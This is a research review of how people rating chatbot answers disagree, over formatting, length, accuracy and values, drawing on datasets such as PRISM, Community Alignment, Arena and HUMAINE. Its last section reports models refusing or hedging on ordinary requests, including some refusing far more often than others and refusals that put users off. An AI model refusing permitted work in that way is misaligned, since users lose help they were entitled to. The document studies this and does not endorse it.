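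Noise can't explain all of the disagreement. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when it had the crowd's average ratings instead. If people differed only by chance, their own past ratings would be no better a guide than the crowd's average. Some of the improvement may come from stable habits, such as using the top of the scale a lot, rather than from values. Noise is also unlikely to explain the partisan gap in perceived slant, because random errors would largely cancel out over so many evaluations.

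CoVal came close to having people repeat a value-laden comparison, because 685 participants returned to prompts they had already judged, but the responses they compared included new ones. Even perfectly consistent ratings would not show that people who disagree want different things from a chatbot. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive will each be consistent. They will keep disagreeing, but possibly only because they interpret the word differently.

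## Does the result depend on how the compared responses were produced?

The result depends heavily on how the compared responses were produced because, as the variance formula implies, raters can reveal a disagreement over a feature only if the responses differ in it. Raters in PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, received identically worded instructions to talk to a chatbot about something that represented their values, but the two datasets' candidate responses were produced differently. PRISM's responses differ mainly in tone, style and refusal, while Community Alignment's differ mainly in topic and values.

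### Independent answers and deliberately diverse ones

PRISM's opening responses came from 21 models that answered independently of one another. Even that many models can offer a narrow range of values. Lily Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested a newer group of 21 models in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and found little variety.

They classified answers on two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the long-running international World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. When a model answered an everyday request four times, at least one answer favoured traditional values in only 15% of cases, and survival values in 30%.

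For Community Alignment, the researchers had a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, write several answers at once, with the instruction that the answers should "represent diverse values". Writing them together lets the model make each answer different from the ones before it. In tests on several models, this instruction raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

One of their test prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" In four independent answers, Llama always offered to discuss the task or take the user's mind off it. When told to represent diverse values, Llama offered a distraction in one answer, but in others it urged the user to break the task into steps, recommended rest and meditation, or suggested not worrying about being productive. These answers were all still short, friendly paragraphs.

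In a further experiment on PRISM, the researchers kept its prompts but replaced its human raters with GPT-4o, which they told to choose the response that best fitted one value, such as "traditional". They trained a small Llama model on these choices, then had GPT-4o judge how often the trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's. A result of 50% means the model learned nothing.

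| Value the judge favoured | Llama's independent answers | PRISM's original responses | Llama's deliberately diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The judge looked for the same value in every column, so the differences between columns came from the candidate responses. When no response was more traditional than the others, the judge's choice was arbitrary, and the model learned nothing about traditional values from it. PRISM's limit of about 50 words may have left less room for responses to express values, but this can't be the main reason, since Llama's longer independent answers did no better overall. A real PRISM rater with strongly traditional values would have faced the same problem as the simulated one.

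### Do people split over values when they can?

Lily Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among Llama's default answer and three answers that the researchers had picked to represent opposite values and a balance between them. The researchers found that choices varied widely within every country but little between countries.

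The differences within countries may be smaller than they look, because much of the variation could be chance. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which was 61% of choices in the United States. By a rough calculation, that leaves about three choices per American on each dimension. If people had picked among the three remaining answers at random, their average scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

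Community Alignment offers a better test, because at least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts. The researchers share these judgments mainly for others to study, and their main results don't include how often people chose different responses to the same prompt.

Even a full analysis wouldn't show how people disagree about abortion, because the researchers wrote the shared prompts with Llama's help and told it to avoid politics, human rights, hate speech and mental health, among other subjects. The prompts cover topics such as travel, writing and careers. Raters could raise political subjects in their own prompts, but, as in PRISM, nobody else judged the responses. One of the four opening responses was always Llama's ordinary answer, so only three represented deliberately diverse values, though all four did from the second turn onwards.

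### Finding what the responses differ in

Someone who reads a few hundred pairs may notice differences in length and miss subtler ones. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the differences without a list of things to look for. It has four steps:

1. **Subtract.** Convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract response B's embedding from response A's.
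2. **Compress.** Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild this difference from 32 features, only about four of which are active (not zero) in a typical pair.
3. **Describe.** Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and ask what distinguishes the responses. Then have a second model apply the description to 300 other pairs, and keep it only if the results correlate with the feature's values.
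4. **Predict.** Estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices, holding length constant.

The second step approximates the difference between the embeddings as

e_A − e_B ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

Each v is a direction in which responses in the dataset often differ, and each z is how far this pair differs in that direction. A positive z means that A shows the feature more, and a negative one means that B does. The fourth step fits a separate equation for each feature:

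P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, and β is the feature's average effect on raters' choices.

The first three steps don't use the ratings. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, meaning features on which the responses differ enough for ratings to reveal a preference. A developer could therefore check whether a set of responses varies in values before paying anyone to rate it. The fourth step identifies the preferences that raters expressed.

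The descriptions are only rough labels. About 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed the check in the third step, and the average correlation was 0.33. Even so, the features predict choices fairly well. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won, so guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model given the full text. The features thus achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 30% in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers, to 93% in Arena.

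A second check uses the written explanations that some of Community Alignment's raters gave for their choices. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the rater's explanation mentioned any of the features active in that pair. The explanation did so 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random, so the features have some connection with the reasons people give. But the check ignored whether the rater liked or disliked a feature, so praise for a list and a complaint about one would both count as a match for the feature about lists.

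### PRISM and Community Alignment compared

PRISM's features are largely about how a model responds and whether it engages with the request, while Community Alignment's are more often about what the response recommends or emphasises, such as luxury, budget choices, tradition or the environment. Movva and colleagues list every described feature in their 2025 preprint. By a rough count, about ten of PRISM's 23 are clearly about tone, formatting or self-reference, such as whether a response mentions being an AI, compared with about three of Community Alignment's 31.

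Many of these substantive differences aren't moral or political. Community Alignment's features include outdoor activities, food and off-the-beaten-path travel. Two people who disagree over whether a chatbot should recommend a luxury hotel disagree about substance as defined here, but a developer would probably have few qualms about giving each of them the recommendation they prefer.

Movva and colleagues think the contrast between the datasets probably comes from how they sampled responses. That is plausible, but the prompts also differed. The shared instruction covers only part of each dataset. PRISM also had unguided and controversy-guided conversations, and Community Alignment had ready-made prompts on everyday subjects. PRISM's features about abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict may come more from its prompts than from its 21 models. The experiment with the simulated rater is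 better evidence for the effect of sampling because it used the same prompts throughout.

The method also identifies the kinds of difference in a dataset but not their overall size. It fits 32 features to every dataset and makes about four of them active for each pair, so the average feature is active in about an eighth of pairs whether the responses are nearly identical or completely opposed. To use the variance formula, a researcher would need to know the size of the differences in comparable units.

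### Which features raters preferred

The effects below are percentage-point changes in a response's predicted chance of winning when it shows the feature more than its rival and both are the same length. Reddit appears because the analysis included pairs of comments by Reddit users.

| Dataset | Feature | Effect | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type (Markdown formatting) | +19 | 45% |
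| PRISM | Doesn't mention being an AI | +8 | 15% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Minimalist, budget-friendly choices | 0 | 14% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 | 13% |
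| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |

An effect of +19 means the more heavily formatted response won about 60% of the time and lost about 40%, a difference of about 19 points. An effect of −34 means the response emphasising sustainability won about a third of the time.

These effects are averages and don't measure disagreement, so raters could have strong but opposite tastes for budget-friendly choices even though the average effect is zero. The effects are also correlations. Each feature is estimated in a separate equation, so a response that emphasises sustainability may have lost partly because it was less practical.

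Raters' dislike of sustainability in responses is unlikely to reflect hostility to environmentalism, since most of those who gave a political position were centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One beginner who asked for help building a website got advice about choosing a web host that runs on renewable energy. Asking a model for diverse values can make it add them where they don't fit the request, and raters who reject the result may be objecting to the digression rather than to the value. Community Alignment makes values easier to measure than PRISM does, but its ratings still reflect relevance as well as values.

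Using one model did not remove style differences from Community Alignment either, though its responses vary less in style than PRISM's. The preference for lists over prose was the largest effect in the dataset, ahead of any feature about topic or values.

Some average preferences also reverse between datasets. Arena's voters favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in a comparison across five datasets. The two groups also had different prompts and models, so the reversal may not come from a difference between the people. A joke might suit someone testing a chatbot for fun and annoy the same person in a conversation about religion.

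### Traits chosen in advance

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, mostly start from a fixed list of traits instead. A language model decides which response in each pair shows a trait more, or that neither does, and the researchers compare its answers with the raters' choices. They summarise the result as

strength = κ × relevance

Kappa here measures how well the trait agrees with the raters' choices, and relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows the trait more than the other. Because strength is kappa times relevance, a strength of 0.10 could mean that raters cared a lot about a trait that seldom varied (0.5 × 0.2) or only a little about one that varied in every pair (0.1 × 1). Strength depends on both what raters prefer and which responses they were shown, as does a feature's contribution to the spread of verdicts.

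Voters in 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024 most favoured structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11). PRISM's participants similarly favoured verbose, confident and factually correct responses, but preferred politer and less casual language than Arena's voters did. This agrees with the reversal over informal tone, even though the two methods are quite different.

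MultiPref allows a cleaner comparison between groups because experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same pairs. Findeis and colleagues split each human group's verdicts into two sets, so the table gives two figures for experts and two for non-experts.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
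| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

These traits are among the five that divided the groups most. Every group favoured them, but experts did so less strongly. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb than experts, and GPT-4 Turbo even simpler ones. The experts may also have disagreed more among themselves over length, which would weaken their average preference too.

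*Diverging Preferences* found that verbosity often divided MultiPref's raters. This is consistent with the similarity between the groups, because each group can include people who prefer short answers.

The list of traits also limits what the analysis can find. Findeis and colleagues set out to study a model's "personality", by which they mainly mean the manner of its responses. None of the favoured traits they report is a moral or political position, but that is to be expected, because they looked mostly for matters of style.

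### What "mostly style" can mean

When researchers say that raters disagree mostly about style, they may mean that style caused most of the disagreements in their dataset, or that people differ more in their taste in style than in their values. The first can be true without the second if the compared responses differed mainly in style, as may be the case in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

Researchers could test the second claim by having the same people judge both independent and deliberately diverse responses to the same prompts. If style accounted for a much smaller share of the disagreement over the diverse responses, its original share would have been due in large part to how the responses were sampled. Researchers would also need to include contentious prompts and keep the diverse answers relevant, or they would again be measuring people's dislike of digressions.

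The right amount of variety for such a test depends on what the developer is deciding. A developer choosing between two ordinary drafts from its own model needs to know what divides users over drafts like those, which may well be style. Ratings of those drafts are little help in deciding whether to let the chatbot take sides on abortion, because neither draft takes a side.

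## How much do individual users differ in their taste for style?

Users appear to differ widely in their taste for links, emoji, tables and lists. Most like longer answers, though some care about length much more than others. The most detailed estimates come from Fradkin and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model of individual tastes to votes on Arena. Their model has no measure of a response's moral or political position, so it can't show whether people differ more over style than over values. Community Alignment allows a limited comparison. Its most divisive feature was stylistic, but three of the next four were substantive.

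### A choice model with different weights for each user

Fradkin and colleagues used 128,317 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025 on responses from 105 language models. They fitted their choice model to 90% of the votes and kept the rest to test its predictions. In simplified form, user i's liking for a response is

U = Σ_k w_ik x_k + q − a_i L(s) + noise

The x's are thirteen features of the response: length, numbered lists, bulleted lists, headers, bold type, tables, emoji, links, reading ease, positive tone, negative tone, assertive wording and tentative wording. Each w is the user's taste weight for one feature, and q is the general appeal of the language model that wrote the response. The term a_i L(s) is the penalty for inaccuracy, where s is the accuracy score that another language model gave the response. L(s) is the average user's loss when s is below 10, and a_i is how much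 user i cares about accuracy compared with the average user.

The weights also depend on the prompt, which the researchers summarised in three numbers. Users could pick either response or reject both as bad, and a tie counted as half a vote for each response. As with reward models, if one response's U is 1 higher than the other's, the user has a 73% chance of choosing it, excluding votes that reject both.

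### Estimating tastes without following anyone

Fradkin and colleagues estimated the spread of tastes from patterns across all the votes, rather than by following the same people over many votes, which would be the obvious method. Arena's data link only some votes to the same person, mostly within one sitting, and the choice model doesn't use those links.

When users are divided over a style feature, accuracy can have less effect on their votes, even if their average taste for that feature is zero. Suppose an accurate response would win 79% of votes against a less accurate but otherwise identical one, and a table is then added to one of the two. If nobody cares about tables, the accurate response still wins 79%. If half of users love tables and half hate them (weights of +2 and −2), it wins only about 65%, whichever response has the table, because many people now vote on the table instead.

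Votes that reject both responses are also evidence of how much users differ. If the same divided users normally reject both 15% of the time, including a table in both responses raises that to about 29%, because far more users who dislike tables start rejecting both than users who like tables stop.

Both patterns could have other causes. If tables made people vote more erratically, accuracy would also have less effect. If tables suit some requests but not others, in ways the three prompt numbers don't capture, a difference between requests would show up in the choice model as a difference between people. The model also can't separate lasting tastes from passing ones, as Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge. One person who likes emoji in the evening but not at work would look the same as two people with opposite tastes.

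They did check whether the method could recover known values, by generating 100 artificial sets of votes from the fitted model and estimating the tastes again. On average, the estimates of the larger standard deviations (above 0.25) were within about 5% of the true values, but estimates of the smallest were unreliable. For negative tone, where the true standard deviation was zero, the average estimate was 0.32. This shows that the method works for large differences if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test those assumptions.

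### Which features divide users

The first two columns of figures below are published estimates for an average prompt. Each weight is for including a link, emoji, table or type of wording at all, or for adding one standard deviation of length or bold type. The third column is the share of users whose taste goes against the average. For links, wording and bold type, this share follows from the first two columns and the choice model's assumption that tastes follow a bell curve.

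| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation across users | Share with the opposite taste | Rough contribution to spread of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% | 0.18 |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% | 0.19 |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% | 0.06 |
| Assertive wording | −0.05 | 0.41 | 45% | 0.08 |
| Tentative wording | −0.10 | 0.30 | 37% | 0.03 |
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% | 0.18 |
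| Bold type | 0.06 | 0.26 | 41% | 0.14 |

Average effects hide most of this variation. If two responses differ only in that one has a table, a user with average tastes picks the one with the table only 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer the one without it. Emoji also have a small positive effect on average, but 46% of users dislike them.

Links have the largest standard deviation, but that figure is also the hardest to interpret because the choice model treats every link alike, whether or not it works. Some of the apparent difference between people who like links and people who don't may instead be a difference between useful and useless links.

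Links also appear in only 4% of responses, compared with 6% for tables and 11% for emoji, so most pairs contain no links for users to disagree about. The last column accounts for this by multiplying the variance of each taste by the average squared gap between two responses. This calculation treats two responses to the same prompt as no more alike than any other two, which overstates the gaps, since two responses to a request for a haiku, for example, will both be short. The adjustment still changes the order, with emoji, length and links contributing about equally and tables much less.

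Length can cause many disagreements even though only 9% of users prefer shorter responses. The average user chooses a response that is one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. Someone who cares a lot about length will often choose the longer response, while someone who hardly cares will choose the shorter one whenever it is slightly better in another way. This may partly explain why *Diverging Preferences* found verbosity behind so many disagreements. The choice model may also understate opposition to long answers, because it assumes that more length is always better or always worse for a given user on a given prompt, so it can't represent someone who prefers three paragraphs to either one or ten.

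The right length also depends on the request. A one-standard-deviation change in one of the three prompt numbers raises the longer response's win rate from 60% to 66%.

### How much people care about accuracy

Accuracy had the largest effect on votes. About 73% of the time, a user with average tastes prefers a response that scores 7 out of 10 for accuracy to an otherwise similar one that scores 3. The same user prefers a 10 to a 7 only 57% of the time.

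Users differ greatly in how much they care about accuracy. The average weight on accuracy is 1 by definition, and the standard deviation is 0.81. About 16% of users give accuracy no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. By the same rough calculation as in the table, differences over accuracy contribute about 0.8 to the spread of verdicts, compared with about 1.0 for all thirteen style features together. So Arena users may differ nearly as much in how much they care about accuracy as in their taste for style.

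It is uncertain how these differences are distributed among users. The choice model assumes that no one prefers inaccurate answers, but a version without that restriction fits the votes about equally well and estimates that 10% of users do. A version that divides users into three groups fits better than either. In that version, 35% of users care very little about accuracy, 48% care roughly a fifth as much as the average, and 17% care more than five times as much as the average.

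Some users who seem indifferent to accuracy probably do care about it. The accuracy scores contain errors, and a user who correctly ignored a wrong score would look as if they didn't care about accuracy. When Fradkin and colleagues had a second language model score a sample of the responses, the two models ranked the responses the same way, counting shared ties, in only 58% of pairs. Where neither model scored a tie, they agreed on which response was better 84% of the time. Users can also miss errors, as the crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* often did, and someone who cares about facts but can't check a claim about tax law will vote much like someone who doesn't care.

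### Tastes the choice model leaves out

None of the thirteen features records the position a response takes. If a user rejects an answer because it favours compulsory voting, the vote can only count as noise in the choice model or be attributed to another difference between the responses, such as assertive wording. Political subjects were probably uncommon, though. A language model sorted most of the prompts into seven broad types, and the largest were information seeking (38%), writing (19%), practical guidance (16%) and coding (13%).

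There is some evidence that users were responding to things the features don't capture. Fradkin and colleagues also let users differ in their taste for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The standard deviation of this taste across users was 0.63, even after allowing for the accuracy and measured style of each response. Users could have liked or disliked these models for their style, their substance or something else.

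The list of style features is incomplete too. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, started from 112 traits that a response might have and had a language model score 10,000 chatbot responses on them. They discarded traits that hardly varied, then looked for groups of traits that rose and fell together. They kept ten:

- persuasive
- elaborate
- casual
- prescriptive
- gentle
- emotionally neutral
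- collaborative
- acknowledges uncertainty
- assumes no prior knowledge
- presents multiple perspectives

The Arena features capture some of these, such as elaborateness, but don't directly measure whether a response is gentle or collaborative. Users may therefore differ more over style than estimated. Several of the ten, such as presenting multiple perspectives, are also partly matters of substance. *APM* doesn't show how much real people differ over any of these traits, because its users are simulated, with preferences that Spohn and colleagues assigned at random.

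### Ranking models for each user

Following the same people over time would help to separate their tastes from noise, but only if each person voted enough times. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 language models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each personal ranking with the ranking based on everyone's votes.

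Gârbacea and colleagues used two methods to rank the models for each user. Elo, which comes from chess, starts every model with the same rating and adjusts it after each vote. Bradley–Terry finds the set of model strengths that best explains all the user's votes at once. The average correlation between personal and overall rankings was 0.43 with Elo but only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. They conclude that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the crowd's.

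That conclusion is too strong, because personal rankings based on so few votes would differ from the overall one even if everyone had the same tastes. These users averaged about 59 prompts each. If each prompt led to one vote, each of the 20 models took part in about six comparisons per user. Over six comparisons, a model with a true win rate of 60% has about a one-in-three chance of doing no better than a model with a true win rate of 40%. To show a difference in taste, the researchers would need to know how low the correlations would fall by chance alone, and they don't report this. The large gap between the results of two methods applied to the same votes is another reason for caution.

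They also tried to predict each user's ranking from the topics and writing style of the user's own prompts. Errors fell by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. If this holds up, it is better evidence of real differences between users, since noise can't be predicted. But they tested the predictions on only 18 users and used those same results to choose the prediction model's design, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new users. People who write different prompts also need different answers, so a coder and a novelist could rank the chatbots differently without having different tastes in style.

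### Taste weights for individual raters

Community Alignment has much more data on some of its raters. Movva and colleagues used raters with at least 200 verdicts and estimated from each person's choices how much weight they gave each feature, holding length constant. They then combined the estimates with a method that separates real differences between raters from estimation error. When they split the raters in half, the weights that varied most between raters in one half also tended to vary most in the other.

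The table shows the five features that varied most and, for comparison, one that varied least. The last column again assumes that tastes form a bell curve.

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation across raters | Share with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
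| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Raters differed by far the most over prose and lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. The share with the opposite taste isn't enough to identify a divisive feature. In the last row, for example, raters disagreed about outdoor activities, but hardly any had a strong preference.

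These figures allow a more direct comparison between style and substance than the Arena estimates do, because the researchers measured every feature in the same unit, its standard deviation across responses. On this scale, the taste for prose over lists contributes three to four times as much to the spread of verdicts as any other feature. But the third, fourth and fifth features all concern what a response talks about or recommends, and raters differed over them about as much as over outlines.

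Like others based on a single dataset, this comparison depends on how much the responses varied. One standard deviation of sustainability would be a larger unit in a set of responses that differed more sharply over environmental policy. Raters may also have differed partly in their patience with irrelevant mentions of sustainability. The shared prompts avoided politics, so the estimates are weak evidence of how far people differ over something like abortion.

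Movva and colleagues then tested whether knowing a rater's taste for prose or lists helped predict their other choices. They began with average weights from people who had rated fewer conversations, then adjusted only the weight on prose for each frequent rater. After 16 conversations, AUC (the measure of prediction they also used for reward models) had risen by up to 1.1%. The gain is small partly because this feature plays a role in only about 16% of pairs. They did not personalise the value-laden features because they considered that riskier, so the test doesn't show how much those features would have added.

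Different groups of raters also disagreed about different things. The weight on prose over lists varied significantly with age, education and gender, but not with politics. The five features that varied with raters' politics were all about content:

- cultural or spiritual reflections
- sustainability
- community and social relationships
- technology-based solutions
- food

This fits the idea that political differences show up in reactions to substance rather than to formatting. But the tests show only that the differences were unlikely to be due to chance, not that they were large. The tests also have no term for individual raters, so a few prolific raters could make a whole group look distinctive.

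### Ties in HUMAINE

HUMAINE, a study by the research platform Prolific, asked people about style and ethics separately. It recruited 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to compare 28 language models (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two anonymous models, usually for about six turns. They then picked the better model, or declared a tie, on four qualities and overall.

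| Quality | What participants compared | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, ethics and safety | Reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety | 65% |
| Core task performance and reasoning | How well the model did the task and reasoned about it | 32–39%, depending on age |
| Communication style and presentation | Language, tone, personality and level of detail | 17–20%, depending on age |
| Overall winner | Everything taken together | 10% |

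(There was also a question about how smoothly the model handled the conversation.)

These figures don't show that people agree about ethics and disagree about style, because a tie is one person's verdict that neither response was better. Suppose 100 people judged the same pair of conversations on ethics and 65 declared a tie. The other 35 might all prefer model A, or 18 might prefer A and 17 prefer B. A low tie rate doesn't show disagreement either, since everyone who picks a winner might pick the same one. HUMAINE can't distinguish these cases because each participant judged only their own conversations.

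Tie rates do show how often people noticed a difference that mattered to them. In most conversations they noticed one in style but not in ethics. The subjects are a likely reason. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and 10.5% as personal advice, and the most common fields were health, sport, technology, cooking and the creative arts. Two chatbots that explain the offside rule will probably differ in tone and detail, but neither has much chance to behave unethically. Petrova and colleagues similarly suggest that open-ended conversations don't reliably bring out these qualities, though they also consider that the models may have become equally safe.

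The tie rates are also evidence against an extreme halo effect. If people had copied their overall verdict onto every quality, they would have declared ties on ethics about 10% of the time too. But there are signs of a milder halo effect. In a pilot study, 514 Americans rated chatbots on 30 qualities, and their ratings of effectiveness and reasoning were so closely related that the researchers couldn't separate the two. Trust and safety were more distinct.

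### Differences between age and political groups

Petrova and colleagues also measured how far each model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

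Some changes in rank would occur by chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. Age differences may also come partly from what participants asked about. If older participants asked more about health and younger ones more about technology, they might have preferred different models even with identical tastes. A model's rank also depends on everything it does, so a shift of 2.8 places doesn't show whether the age groups disagreed about tone, accuracy or something else.

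The smaller shift for politics is weak evidence about values. Democrats and Republicans who ask for recipes and match results have little reason to prefer different models, even if they would strongly disagree about an answer on immigration.

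## Are refusals and hedging matters of style or of values?

Refusals and hedging can be matters of either style or values. Whether a chatbot should help with a questionable request is a question of values, while how politely it declines is mostly a question of style. Hedging can amount to taking a position when the question is moral, but hedging about a fact has more to do with accuracy. Existing datasets rarely separate the decision to decline from its wording, because raters see both together.

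### One request, four answers

Suppose a user writes, "Write me a fake doctor's note so that I can take Friday off work." A chatbot could respond in at least four ways:

- Comply: "To whom it may concern: I saw this patient today and advise rest until Monday."
- Refuse curtly: "I can't help with that."
- Refuse with a lecture: "I can't help with that. Faking a note is dishonest, and it's unfair to the colleagues who would have to cover for you."
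- Refuse with an alternative: "I can't write a fake note, but I can help you ask your manager for Friday off."

Raters who split between the note and the curt refusal probably disagree about values, such as whether a chatbot should help someone deceive an employer. The curt refusal and the lecture both decline to provide the note, so raters who split over them may disagree only about tone. But the lecture also makes a moral claim, and a rater who thinks the claim is wrong disagrees about substance. The alternative is both friendlier and more useful than the curt refusal, so a rater could prefer it for its style or its substance.

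The choice between the note and the lecture is the hardest to interpret. A rater who picks the note may see nothing wrong with the deception, or might have accepted a refusal that didn't scold. Real refusals often create this problem. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models word their refusals, reports that 90% of refusals were explicit, that no model softened them with hedges, and that they tended to criticise the request.

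Models differ in how often they refuse and in how they do it. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models requests that force a choice between two values. Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others, but usually explained why and suggested other ways to help. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rate of refusing without elaboration. Votes between such models combine raters' reactions to whether a model refused with their reactions to how it refused.

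### Hedging about facts and about values

A chatbot's response can sound cautious in three ways. "Researchers disagree about how much fines raise turnout" is a claim about the evidence that a rater could check. "Whether voting should be compulsory depends on how you weigh duty against freedom" declines to take a side in a moral dispute, and no fact-check could settle whether it should have taken one. A stray "perhaps" may be just a manner of speaking. Fradkin and colleagues found that Arena users differ in their taste for tentative wording, but a measure of wording is unlikely to tell the three apart.

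People can dislike a non-answer even when no values are at stake. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 responses each to factual questions, leaving out subjects such as politics and religion. Some responses were true and some were deliberately false. In four of the five groups, other responses were refusals, which said that the chatbot was unable to answer and, in some groups, that it had too little information or that the information conflicted. Participants were more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones.

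The explanations raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants with a strong need for closure (a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity) gave lower overall ratings to chatbots that refused. They did not show a stronger preference for definite answers when they rated responses one at a time. Some disagreement over non-answers may therefore come from temperament, and a dataset of single comparisons could miss it.

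### Refusals and neutrality in three datasets

Movva and colleagues found that refusals and neutrality had large average effects on a response's chance of winning in Arena, HH-RLHF and PRISM. The effects are again in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature | Effect | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
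| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial subjects | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information in reply to a prompt about abortion | +11 | 4% |

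Arena's voters marked down refusals, while HH-RLHF's raters marked down compliance with violent or illegal requests. Overcautious refusals on Arena don't fully explain the difference. When Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, they found cases where one model correctly refused a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content.

The two groups of raters may have different values, but they also had different tasks. Arena's visitors write their own prompts and pick the response they prefer, so someone who asks for something toxic usually wants it. Anthropic built part of HH-RLHF by having people try to provoke harmful answers and then mark the more harmful one. A rater could follow those instructions without personally objecting to either answer.

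How raters judge refusals also depends on the prompt. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Stefan Pasch found that refusals did less badly in Arena when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content. All the votes came from the same website, so instructions can't explain that difference, but different people may write the sensitive prompts. To find out how much the raters themselves differ, researchers would need to have Arena visitors and HH-RLHF crowdworkers judge the same pairs under the same instructions.

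PRISM participants disliked responses that withheld an opinion and also responses that asserted one. These preferences are compatible because a response can engage with a question without taking a side, for example by setting out the main arguments about abortion in detail without choosing between them. Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted this kind of engaged but balanced answer. This fits participants' liking for reasoning and nuance, and the lower scores that Kirk and colleagues found for refusal phrases.

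These averages are compatible with a lot of disagreement. An effect of −8 means that participants still preferred the more opinionated response about 46% of the time. Many participants may like a chatbot with opinions, or they may like one that shares theirs. We can't tell which from PRISM, because almost every response had only one rater. The feature with the +9 effect combines formality, which is a matter of style, with avoiding partisan language, which can change what an answer asserts.

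### Changing the decision or the wording

A fairer test of the decision to refuse would hold the request constant. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes close. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and comply with a nearly identical one later. Kireyev used logs of real conversations to compare how often users sent another message in the two cases. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that gave precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect.

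This is good evidence that refusals can put people off, but it covers refusals of every tone. Continuing a conversation also doesn't signal approval. In one case, the estimate suggested that refusals made people more likely to continue, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request.

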